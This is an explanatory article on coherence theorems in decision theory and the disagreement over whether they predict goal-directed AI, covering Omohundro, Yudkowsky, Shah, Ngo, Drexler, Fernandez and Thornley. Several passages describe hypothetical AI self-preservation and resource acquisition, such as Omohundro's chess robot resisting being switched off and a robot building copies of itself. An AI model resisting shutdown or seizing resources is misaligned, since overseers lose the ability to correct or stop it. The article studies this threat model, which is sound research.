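# Do coherence theorems tell us anything about the goals of future AI systems? The arguments and the disagreement among researchers

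## What coherence theorems say and how they came to be used in arguments about AI

Coherence theorems are mathematical results about agents whose choices or beliefs meet certain consistency conditions. They show that an agent whose choices meet the conditions acts as though it had given every outcome a score, weighted each score by the outcome's probability, and picked the option with the highest total. Economists and statisticians proved the best-known results in the 1940s and 1950s as part of a theory of rational choice by people. Since 2007, some AI researchers have used them to argue that very capable machines will end up satisfying the conditions and will pursue goals in ways dangerous to people. Other researchers think the theorems support almost no predictions about machines, and some deny that any existing result deserves the name "coherence theorem".

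The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "agent" to mean an entity, usually a person, that can deliberate and act. Writers on AI use the word more loosely, for any system that selects actions.

### Preferences, lotteries and utility

The theory starts from preferences. An agent strictly prefers A to B if it picks A when it has to choose between them. It weakly prefers A to B if it either strictly prefers A or is exactly indifferent. Preferences in this sense are patterns in choices, so a machine can have them whether or not it has anything like desires.

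A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If every outcome is certain, only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as scores of 100, 5 and 4. The sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter when the agent faces risk.

Decision theorists represent risk with lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a lottery with three possible prizes: a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. Its average payout is $180. Now suppose that an agent's utilities for $100, $150, $200 and $300 are 10, 14, 16 and 19. The lottery's expected utility is the average of the utilities, weighted by probability:

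(0.5 × 10) + (0.3 × 19) + (0.2 × 16) = 13.9

A guaranteed $150 has a utility of 14, so this agent takes it over a lottery that pays more on average. The choice is consistent because the utilities already reflect the agent's caution about money.

An expected utility maximizer is an agent whose choices fit this pattern for some utility function. The definition doesn't specify how the agent arrives at its choices or what it cares about, which could be money, other people's health or the number of paperclips in the world.

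### A money pump

The usual argument that choices should fit the pattern begins with an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The agent will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and $10, and a trader makes it three offers.

| Offer | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $1 | C | $9 |
| 2 | C and $1 | B | $8 |
| 3 | B and $1 | A | $7 |

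The agent now holds A again but is $3 poorer. It preferred each swap to keeping what it had, but it would have done better by refusing all three. A strategy is dominated when some available alternative is never worse and sometimes better by the agent's own preferences, so accepting these offers is a dominated strategy. A series of trades like this is called a money pump, and the trader can repeat it until the agent runs out of money.

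No utility function describes the agent, because it would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. Any of the six strict orderings of A, B and C would avoid the problem, so the money pump doesn't determine what the agent should prefer. The pump also works only if the agent values money, its preferences stay fixed between trades, and somebody offers the trades.

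### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

An agent can have preferences without cycles and still fall far short of maximizing expected utility. Guaranteeing that it does so takes four conditions, or axioms, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. The mathematician Lionel Levine restates their theorem in *Math for AI Safety* (2026), a survey for colleagues new to the field. Below, L, M and N are lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, L ≽ M means that the agent weakly prefers L to M, and pL + (1 − p)N is the compound lottery that leads to L with probability p and otherwise to N.

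- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. The agent prefers one of the two or is exactly indifferent. It never finds them impossible to compare.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. This rules out the cycle in the money pump.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers L to M and M to N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M and some other mixture is worse. No outcome is so bad that the agent rejects every gamble containing it, however small its probability.
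- Independence: for any p above 0 and below 1, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that

L ≽ M exactly when the expected value of u under L is at least its expected value under M.

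The only other functions that describe the same agent as u are those of the form au + b, with a above zero, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The converse also holds, so an agent that violates any of the axioms is not an expected utility maximizer over those outcomes.

The proof constructs utilities from the agent's preferences. It assigns utility 1 to the best outcome, say $300, and 0 to the worst, say nothing. By continuity, for every outcome in between there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The proof defines p as the outcome's utility. If the agent is indifferent between a sure $100 and a 60% chance of $300, then $100 has utility 0.6. By independence, the agent is also indifferent when that gamble replaces the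 $100 inside a larger lottery, so a coin flip between $100 and nothing is exactly as good as a 30% chance of $300. Repeating the substitution reduces every lottery to some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. The agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

Money pumps appear nowhere in the theorem or its proof. The axioms are assumptions, so anyone applying the theorem to a real agent needs a separate reason to think the agent satisfies them. The conclusion is also an "as if" claim, because u summarizes the agent's choices and need not be stored inside the agent.

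Two other results often come up alongside this one. Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 doesn't take probabilities as given. It derives both a utility function and the agent's own probabilities from preferences that satisfy a different set of axioms. Dutch book arguments, which concern only beliefs, show that an agent whose betting prices break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. For example, an agent who values a $1 ticket on heads at 60 cents and a $1 ticket on tails at 70 cents will pay $1.30 for a pair of tickets that returns exactly $1.

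### Omohundro's step from economics to machines

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was working on self-improving software, seems to have been the first to use these results to predict the behavior of AI. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that systems able to modify themselves will converge on the design that von Neumann's economics describes. He also predicted that they will show four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

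Omohundro explained his reasoning in a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco that September, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). He conceded that an AI system with a complicated history has no obvious reason to obey a list of axioms. He thought it was a much stronger argument that a system is worse off if it violates them. So he replaced the axioms with "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit from its own point of view. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles and waste time and fuel. This version of the cycle doesn't need a trader. Omohundro concluded that a system with no vulnerabilities "must behave as a rational economic agent".

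He illustrated the difference between evolution and self-improvement with a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper for a month. Evolution removes a flaw like that only if shiny bumpers are common enough to affect survival. A system that inspects its own design could look for every possible vulnerability, including ones that no situation has yet exposed, and would have an incentive to remove them.

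The proof is in an appendix to the 2007 paper. Smith (2008), in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability*, summarizes it and praises it for needing only one axiom, the avoidance of ridiculous exploitability. The proof handles risk by having a bookie trade with the agent. Suppose an agent values A at $70 and B at $30 but would pay $60 for a coin flip between them. The bookie sells it the coin flip for $60, tosses the coin, and buys back the prize for $70 if it is A or $30 if it is B. On average the buyback costs $50, so the bookie makes an average of $10 a round. The agent still gains $10 whenever A comes up, so its loss becomes nearly certain only over many rounds. The proof also assumes that the agent starts with a price for everything. This assumption is close to completeness, and critics have since questioned it.

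A second paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. It is about systems with harmless goals, and it describes the drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro presented the paper in Memphis that March and posted a transcript of the talk as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). His example was a chess-playing robot. The robot can't win games once it is switched off, so it will resist being switched off. More computing hardware and energy would help it win, so it will try to get them, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in the process.

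Omohundro's argument contains two inferences that need different support. The first is that self-improvement turns a system into an expected utility maximizer, and the second is that a maximizer will protect itself and gather resources. For the second, Omohundro gave the robot a utility function that counts chess games won in the future. The expected utility theorem permits that function, but it also permits functions under which being switched off does not reduce utility. The claim that almost any goal leads to the same drives is therefore an additional claim about which goals machines are likely to have.

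### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), opened his introductory Stanford lecture *The AI Alignment Problem* (May 5, 2016) with coherence. In the abridged transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, he explains why the field talks about utility functions rather than the methods used to train machines. He says that if you avoid a certain set of self-defeating behaviors, you "will be behaving as if you have a utility function", and he expects sufficiently advanced agents to have lost most of those behaviors. He then considers a robot whose utility is 1 when a cauldron is full and 0 when it is empty. The robot keeps pouring because more water always makes it slightly more probable that the cauldron is full. It also builds other robots to carry on in case something happens to it, though nobody instructed it to survive.

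He developed the first half of this in an essay, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), written for the explanatory website Arbital and reposted in 2019. In one example, a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible from a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. An administrator who buys the transplant instead of the machine could have saved two more lives and kept $900,000. If no rearrangement of the money would save more lives, the administrator's purchases are consistent with a single price per life, setting aside complications with options too large for the remaining budget. This is true even if the administrator would be appalled to name such a price.

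One of the essay's examples concerns the independence axiom. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If u is utility and u($0) = 0, the first preference requires u($1 million) to be greater than 0.9 × u($5 million). The second requires 0.45 × u($5 million) to be greater than 0.5 × u($1 million). Doubling both sides makes 0.9 × u($5 million) greater than u($1 million), which contradicts the first requirement. The economist Maurice Allais made this pattern famous.

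Yudkowsky turns it into a money pump with a switch. A coin toss will decide whether the agent gets nothing or gets the option selected by the switch. Position A gives a certain million, and position B gives a 90% chance of five million. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50% chance of one million and B to a 45% chance of five million. The agent prefers B, so it pays a penny to move the switch. If the coin comes up in its favor, it then prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back. Leaving the switch at A would have saved it two cents, or one cent if the coin had gone the other way. But an agent that moved the switch to B and stuck to its plan would escape the pump, so the example works only on agents that choose afresh at each point.

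In a footnote to the essay, Yudkowsky calls these demonstrations intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist. For the real argument about risk, he refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, a result from statistics that he says he cannot reduce to a simple demonstration. He relies more on the claim that many different results point to probabilities and utilities, and that no rival framework has anything like that support. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* divides the results into two kinds. Some show that an agent without consistent preferences must be following a dominated strategy. Others only map some property of the agent's decisions or beliefs onto a mathematical structure. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is of the second kind, but the argument about AI needs the first, which involves a loss.

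The essay's claim about machines is also more qualified than its reputation suggests. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. He expects a machine much smarter than people to look approximately coherent to them, because any mistakes it still makes will be too subtle for them to spot.

### The argument in four steps

Put together, the two authors' claims give the following argument. Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of it.

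1. Agents with inconsistent choices pursue dominated strategies. This is mostly a matter for mathematics and philosophy: which of the four axioms can an agent violate without exposing itself to a loss?
2. Very capable AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies. No theorem can establish this. It depends on what training, competition and self-modification do to a system, and on measurements of whether AI models become more consistent as they become more capable.
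3. So very capable AI systems will look like expected utility maximizers. This follows if the losses in step 1 cover every axiom. Researchers can also test it directly, by checking how well a utility function fits the choices that a model makes.
4. So these systems will be goal-directed and will seek instrumental goals. Goal-directed behavior steers toward particular outcomes across varied circumstances, and instrumental goals are things that help with many other aims, such as resources or continued operation. The evidence here consists of mathematical results on what follows from maximization alone and what follows once one adds assumptions about goals and resources, together with observations of how AI systems act.

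Researchers' opinions give only indirect evidence about the argument as a whole, by indicating how well its steps have held up under examination.

Present-day statements tend to be more qualified than these four lines. Levine writes that competition "may" select for agents that a model of maximization fits well. He adds a point that Omohundro's account lacks, which is that developers now train AI agents mainly by reinforcement learning, scoring their actions with a numerical reward. He also warns that a trained agent often does not adopt that reward as its objective.

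Researchers disagree about whether this argument works. Some think the theorems imply little or nothing about how AI systems will behave. The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behavior maximizes some utility function, which would make step 3 empty and leave step 4 unsupported. Other critics attack step 1 by questioning completeness. Researchers on the opposing side consider the theorems a central part of the case for risk, because they explain why machines of very different designs would all come to act like the chess robot once they were good enough at getting results. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a moderate version of this second view against Shah. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a companion page from the same research group, AI Impacts, accepts that advanced AI need not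 be coherent or goal-directed. It still finds "non-zero pressure" toward both in systems that already have preferences, though this pressure might often be too weak to matter.

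## The proof that any behavior maximizes some utility function

Step 3 of the argument claims that very capable AI systems will look like expected utility maximizers. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) accepted this claim but objected that it is true of every possible system, including useless ones. If so, the claim is vacuous because it rules out no behavior. A short proof supports his objection.

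### The construction

A history is a full sequence of situations and actions over time. Here it means everything the agent has observed and done up to the moment when it acts. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history, including histories that never happen. Take any policy at all and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

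Suppose the agent runs for n steps and its utility is the sum of its scores. Each step adds at most 1, so no policy can total more than n. The policy used to define U scores 1 at every step, however the world responds, so its expected utility is n under any probabilities for those responses. A policy with some chance of acting differently has some chance of scoring 0 at a step, so its expected total is below n. The policy used to define U therefore maximizes expected utility, and the proof doesn't depend on which policy that was.

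Shah's simplest example is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it runs for three steps and can either twitch or keep still at each one. Its policy is to twitch after every history, so a twitch scores 1 and keeping still scores 0.

| Behavior | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitches every time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Twitches twice, then keeps still | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
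| Twitches once, then keeps still | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Never twitches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four remaining sequences total 1 or 2. The robot gets the highest possible score, so it is a perfect expected utility maximizer.

In this case U looks like a count of twitches, and one reader worried that a machine maximizing such a count would be dangerous after all, because it would have to keep itself in working order. The worry exposes a gap in the construction, since the policy used to define U may not maximize it when the agent's actions affect how long it runs. Suppose the robot's battery dies after three steps, and add a third action, fetching a spare that provides 100 more. A robot that only twitches scores 3, while one that fetches the spare first scores 0 for that step and then twitches 102 times.

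An earlier version of the construction, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), avoids this problem. It was meant to show that a reward function for well-behaved AI exists at least in principle. It rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to a chosen set, so an agent that departs from the chosen behavior even once gets nothing from then on. The robot that fetches the battery now scores 0, and the one that only twitches scores 3. In general, an agent that first departs from the policy at step t finishes with t − 1 points, while staying with the policy would have earned it at least t. A coauthor pointed out the difference to Shah, who replied that he had been assuming a run with no end, in which case either version works.

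The battery also separates a machine whose goal is to twitch as much as possible from one that merely twitches. They act alike until the battery runs low, when the first protects itself, like Omohundro's chess robot, and the second stops. Shah told the worried reader that a robot that breaks down must have been maximizing a utility function that favored breaking down at exactly that moment. He meant this to sound absurd, because a theory that can explain a breakdown this way could have explained anything else the robot did.

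### How the money pump disappears

The same freedom makes the cyclic trader from the money pump consistent, even though it pays $3 to end up with A again. If utility can depend on time, the agent's utility can be its final money in dollars, plus 3 for holding C after the first offer, 3 for holding B after the second and 3 for holding A after the third.

| Offers accepted | Final money | Points for holdings | Utility |
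|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| First only | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| First and second | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| All three | 7 | 9 | 16 |

Accepting every offer is now the best strategy, and the trader who seemed to be exploiting the agent is selling it something it wants. A tourist who pays to ride a scenic railway around a loop also ends up at the starting point with less money. If utility can depend on the whole history, the construction is even simpler, because the function can assign 1 to the history in which the agent accepts all three offers and 0 to every other history.

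Richard Ngo illustrates this in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) with an agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The agent has wasted $150 if it cares only about where it is, but it may care about the whole journey and like travelling in circles, in which case it has wasted nothing.

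### Histories and world states

Anyone applying the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has to decide what counts as an outcome. It could be a world state (a snapshot of the world at one moment) or a complete history. The axioms constrain behavior very little when outcomes are histories.

An agent has intransitive preferences if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To detect this, an observer needs to see three choices among the same three outcomes. But if outcomes are histories, the agent never faces the same outcome twice, because by the second choice its history includes the first. James Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996) had already argued, about people, that options available at different times are different options, so behavior alone can never reveal an intransitive preference. Shah later came across the paper and said that it had basically all of his post's technical content. Dreier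 proposed asking people whether they had been treating the options as different, and calling them inconsistent if they had not. This would be harder to do with a machine, whose answer might have little to do with what produced its choices.

Defining utility over histories can also remove violations of the independence axiom. The usual Allais choices violate the axiom when outcomes are amounts of money. Over histories, getting nothing after turning down a certain million is a different outcome from getting nothing when no certain million was available. Suppose $5 million has a utility of 1, $1 million has 0.85, an ordinary nothing has 0, and nothing after turning down a certain million has −1. A 90% chance of $5 million then has an expected utility of (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −1) = 0.8, which is less than the 0.85 of the certain million. A 45% chance of $5 million has an expected utility of 0.45,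 which is more than the 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 of a 50% chance of $1 million, so both of the usual choices maximize expected utility.

Shah also considers a world without chance, where the agent can predict everything. Continuity and independence concern lotteries, so they would not apply there, and Shah concludes that the axioms would require only transitive preferences over outcomes. Yet a superintelligent machine should be no less dangerous in such a world. Anyone who derives the danger from the theorem would therefore have to derive it from transitivity alone, and Shah thinks people who see this will agree that something has gone wrong in the argument.

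In his view, the theorem shows how to describe a set of choices compactly. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs, so a full list of an agent's choices between pairs has 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over the ten outcomes, and the theorem reduces an agent's choices among all of them to ten numbers. Those numbers can be anything, so the theorem doesn't restrict how a machine ranks particular outcomes, and whether the machine is dangerous depends on that ranking.

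The constraint is much tighter when outcomes are world states. Suppose the twitching robot has an arm that is either on the left or on the right, and a state records only where the arm is. The arm starts on the left, and three twitches move it right, left and right again. If the right-hand state has more utility, the robot should move once and stop, and if the left-hand state has more, it should never move. Twitching is optimal only if the two states have equal utility. The cyclic trader's behavior isn't optimal either, because A with $7 is a worse state than A with $10.

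Money pump stories usually treat outcomes as something like world states, which are snapshots of the world at one moment. Shah objects that utility functions over snapshots leave out things people care about, and that the theorem gives no reason to expect an AI system to have such a utility function. For example, a person may want to play a great song all the way through, and would not be satisfied to play only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. A utility function over snapshots can't capture this preference, because a snapshot of the last note doesn't distinguish the two cases.

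### Ngo's extension

Yudkowsky claims that sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent. Ngo tried to find a version of this claim that would apply to agents people can observe. The theorem concerns hypothetical preferences, at a single moment, among lotteries with known probabilities. An observer sees one sequence of real choices by an agent with imperfect information, so the definition of coherence needs to be extended to cover them.

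If preferences are over histories, which Ngo calls trajectories, every sequence of actions counts as coherent. He regards this as decisive against using that definition to predict how agents will appear. Defining preferences over states gave him several other problems:

- It excludes reasonable goals. An author might want at least one person to read a certain book every year for a thousand years. No single state of the world contains enough information to settle whether that happened. People who care about keeping promises or acting honorably also care about more than the final state.
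- An agent that is indifferent among all states can do anything at all without being inconsistent. One can rule out agents that are indifferent too often, but someone has to decide how often that is.
- With imperfect information, a coherent agent only has to do what it believes is best. Since an observer sees a limited number of actions, some strange set of initial beliefs will always justify them. The twitching robot might be certain that stopping would blow up the planet.
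- Real agents never return to quite the same state. The traveler who gets back to San Francisco is older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the trip. So even the circular journey stops being a clear case of inconsistency.

The claim has content only if someone sorts outcomes by the features people find important, limits the agent to reasonable beliefs, and forbids excessive indifference. Those conditions come from human judgment, and Ngo thinks the standard mathematical arguments no longer apply once they are added. He would stop using formal coherence to predict real behavior and instead talk openly about goal-directedness, which is subjective but doesn't exclude any goals that people have. In a later note, he said he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the overall argument.

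The problem about returning to the same state is probably the least serious on Ngo's list. A psychologist who offers someone the same ice cream twice ignores small differences between the two occasions, and can still learn something about whether the person's choices are consistent. The list shows that nobody can test a claim about coherence until it specifies a set of outcomes, but not that every choice of outcomes is arbitrary.

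### What Shah claims and what he does not

Shah distinguishes two arguments for expecting goal-directed AI. The first is that we can infer that a system has goals just from knowing that it is intelligent. The second is that people are particularly likely to build systems with goals. He argues only against the first.

Shah relies on intuition to decide which behavior counts as goal-directed, and gives three examples that don't: the twitching robot, an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A", and an agent that follows a table listing a randomly chosen action for every history. All three maximize some utility function. Nobody can exploit them in any particular way either, because it is hard to say that they have preferences a trader could exploit.

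One could object that none of the three is intelligent. Shah asks the reader to imagine that such an agent contains a part that can predict the future very accurately and work out how to bring about different outcomes, but has no influence on what the agent does. That system would be intelligent and have no goals. He "wholeheartedly" agrees that nobody would build it, but he claims that the argument has to include some fact of this kind about what people would build.

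He expects a system that explicitly stores a utility function and maximizes it to be goal-directed most of the time, since a function that fits inside a machine must be fairly simple. In a review of the post a year later, he wrote that people will probably build goal-directed agents, but that the theorems don't support this prediction because they only describe how an agent with goals should think. Around the same time, he said deep reinforcement learning would likely produce strongly goal-directed systems, though this wasn't beyond reasonable doubt.

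The objection mainly undermines step 4, where the argument moves from maximization to goals and self-protection. Omohundro defined an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world, then argued that it would become a maximizer and acquire the drives he described. Shah denies that we can reason in the other direction, from maximization to goals. A related worry is that even a slightly wrong utility function could lead to catastrophe. If utility functions give each history 1 or 0, then wrongly giving a 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe is a slight, harmless error. The worry makes sense for errors about large matters, such as whether people care if their experiences reflect reality, but functions about such matters already describe agents with goals.

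It is less clear whether Yudkowsky ever held the view Shah attacks. On Arbital, Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability to the claim that any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have been through strong, general optimization, which makes the claim a forecast rather than something a theorem proves. One reviewer reads Yudkowsky as saying that if an agent has goals, expected utility maximization is the right way to model it, which Shah does not dispute. Shah's defense is that many people concerned with AI risk did hold the view he attacks, and that readers of Yudkowsky's essay and talk came away with it.

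Grace, who disputes Shah's conclusion with an argument about probabilities rather than logical entailment, lists Ngo as agreeing with Shah and Eric Drexler as making a related argument. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler takes an engineering perspective. He expects advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a bounded task, and thinks researchers have given utility-maximizing agents too large a role in their picture of the future. In his view, modeling AI systems as rational agents with utilities draws on unstated analogies with people, and a system can acquire human-like skills without anything like a person's life goals.

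Drexler argues that optimization can even make a system narrower. A competitive race car can't carry a load of passengers, and an efficient translation program will never plan a route for a vehicle, because abilities outside the task use resources and optimization removes them. If a task is bounded in time, space and scope, remote and long-term effects add nothing to the score, so the system has no reason to pursue them. Unlike the twitching robot, which is harmless but useless, a translation program is useful and can reasonably be described as maximizing something, yet it has no open-ended goals. Drexler's conclusion depends on people continuing to build AI this way, and he says that doing so would not guarantee good outcomes.

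### The reply from simplicity

U(h, a) restates the policy. Many people's first reaction is that a real machine is much more likely to have a simple utility function, such as the number of chess games it wins. One of Leike's co-authors gave a physical version of this reply, arguing that a table with an arbitrary action for every history would be larger than the universe. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 10^100 sequences of observations over 100 steps, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Shah agreed with the broader point but noted that the twitching robot doesn't need a table, only a random number generator connected to some motors.

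Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts Shah's argument as sound and proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behavior does so by modeling it as an expected utility maximizer. The twitching robot can be predicted by a program that prints "twitch" over and over, and a program that models the whole world and searches for the action with the best consequences according to U would be longer and no more accurate. The choice of programming language changes the lengths by at most a fixed amount, so it can't make much difference to which systems count as goal-directed.

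Fernandez also gives a version that depends on the observer. A system seems goal-directed to you if treating it as a maximizer is your best way of predicting it. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle work through its code on paper, but they can predict it better by asking which move would help it win. Fernandez expects most systems that people should model this way to seek computing power and try to survive.

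Shah replied that this proves too much. Many of his relatives can best model a laptop as pursuing some goal, but that gives them no reason to worry that it will take over the world. The example is a good objection to the version that depends on the observer but a weaker one to the version about the shortest program, since a short program that predicts a laptop would presumably resemble the laptop's own software. Another reader pointed out a practical drawback of the shortest-program version. Finding out whether a system is best modeled as a maximizer requires working out how it behaves, and anyone who has done that can check directly whether it will deceive people.

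A simple utility function also has to make correct predictions. "The number of twitches" is about as simple as a utility function can be, and it fits the robot perfectly until the battery runs low, when it wrongly predicts that the robot will fetch a spare. Fernandez's post ends with the claim that matters for the argument about AI, which is that most systems more intelligent than people will be best modeled as maximizers or something close. Fernandez leaves the defense of that claim to another post.

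### The reply that outcomes should be restricted

Another reader told Shah that he was arguing against a claim nobody had intended, since Yudkowsky's essay is all about world states. Shah agreed that the intended argument restricts what counts as an outcome, but he objected to presenting its conclusion as a consequence of mathematics when the restriction rests on intuition. He also doubted that world states are restrictive enough, unless they are so coarse that they record only what people care about.

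A reader of Ngo's post suggested a more careful restriction, under which utility functions are defined over groups of histories. Two histories belong to the same group if no optimization process in our part of the universe is likely to tell them apart. If a robot twitches in one particular random pattern, nobody cares about the exact pattern, so the robot's history shares a group with histories that contain other patterns. No utility function over groups can rank the robot's own pattern above the rest, so Shah's construction fails.

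This gives the claim some content, though a function that gives every group the same utility still fits any behavior. The person who proposed the grouping was also unsure what larger conclusion it would support. Drawing up the groups requires already knowing what optimizers in our world care about. Ngo answered that if the argument relies on facts about which goals to expect, coherence doesn't add much to it. Defenders can try to supply such facts, for example by arguing that developers train AI systems on results and that training removes preferences for peculiar histories. That argument may be right, but it needs evidence about training.

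### The reply from counterfactual behavior

In the most productive exchange, a critic told Shah that the claim that "all behavior can be rationalized" as expected utility maximization was wildly misleading. The critic argued that anyone can find a utility function that fits a single run of behavior, but that this is harder if they also know what the system would have done in other situations, which people can find out for many systems. The critic's example was an *E. coli* bacterium searching for food. It has limited resources and has to use them efficiently, and a coherence theorem would yield predictions about its movements that could turn out to be false.

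Shah conceded that expected utility maximization is not vacuous if one knows the agent's counterfactual behavior. But U(h, a) has a value for every history, including those that never happen, so it fits even a complete list of what an agent would do. Counterfactual knowledge helps only if some outcomes count as the same from one situation to the next. If a given amount of sugar is the same outcome whether the bacterium finds it to the left or to the right, an observer can compare its choices and may find that it wastes energy. This reply therefore also relies on restricting what counts as a different outcome, though the restriction is easy to defend for a hungry bacterium.

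Shah thinks his conclusion stands. He was addressing an argument that starts only from the premise that an AI system is intelligent, and no one can infer from that premise what the system would do in other circumstances. People could collect that information about a particular system and judge how coherent and goal-directed it is, but then they would no longer be reasoning from intelligence alone. He also agrees that the theorems yield predictions once one adds assumptions about resources and what the agent wants them for. He said that at most he might change his title to say that coherence arguments do not imply AI risk, and that the post would be effectively the same. The critic called this a fair answer, but still complained that many readers of the post had come away thinking coherence arguments are much harder to apply to real systems than they are.

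## Whether avoiding sure losses requires a utility function

If everyone agrees on a list of outcomes, an agent's choices can be inconsistent. Step 1 of the coherence argument is then that an agent that no utility function describes is liable to pursue dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, checked the results that people cite for this claim and concluded that none establishes it. Most don't mention losses. The rest either concern only beliefs or assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

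Thornley rejects even the weak claim that each such agent would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. Other critics object that those situations may never arise, but he does not rely on that.

### What the cited theorems assume and conclude

| Result | Assumptions | Conclusion | Involves a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Four axioms about preferences, including completeness | The agent maximizes expected utility | No |
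| Savage | A different set of axioms about preferences, with no probabilities given | The agent maximizes expected utility, using its own probabilities | No |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another set of axioms about preferences | The agent maximizes expected utility | No |
| Cox | Axioms about degrees of belief | The beliefs have the structure of probabilities | No |
| Dutch books | The agent bets in line with its beliefs | It can suffer a guaranteed loss exactly when its beliefs, or its way of updating them, break the rules of probability | Yes |
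| Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | Yes |

Dutch book arguments don't support step 1 because they don't constrain preferences. An agent can have coherent probabilities and still violate any of the four axioms.

The complete class theorem matters more, since Yudkowsky sent readers to it for the real argument about risk. Suppose, for example, that it will either rain or stay dry, and each policy has a utility in each case. Carrying an umbrella scores 7 if it rains and 5 if it stays dry, leaving it at home scores 0 and 10, and carrying a broken one scores 3 and 4. Carrying the broken umbrella is dominated, because carrying a working one does better in both cases. The other two policies are undominated, and each maximizes expected utility for some probability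 of rain. Carrying the working umbrella is best if that probability is above 5/12, and leaving it at home is best if it is below.

The proof assumes that the agent already has utilities. As Thornley explains, it treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are the policy's utilities in the various cases. It then separates the available points from those that would dominate the agent's policy, and derives the probabilities from the boundary between the two sets. Without completeness, each coordinate has no single value, so the proof can't begin.

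He finds a similar gap in Omohundro's 2007 proof, which was supposed to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities alone. An agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited, so it has a reason to avoid cycles. But an agent without cycles may still leave many pairs of options unranked, which Omohundro overlooked.

That leaves money-pump arguments for the individual axioms. They are not theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how an agent will behave when it faces a series of offers.

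### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness can look trivial because an agent that has to choose between two options will choose one of them, and if its choice varies from one occasion to another, it is natural to call the agent indifferent.

Thornley's reply starts with two pots of money that hold $10 each. An agent that is indifferent between them will prefer either pot as soon as someone adds a dollar to it. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. In that case they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap rather than indifference, and this violates completeness. The gap remains even if they choose between the egg and the album arbitrarily.

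Philosophers call this test the small improvement argument. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact rationality conditions under which this test and two related ones reveal incompleteness. It concludes that a positive result need not be a problem for rational choice.

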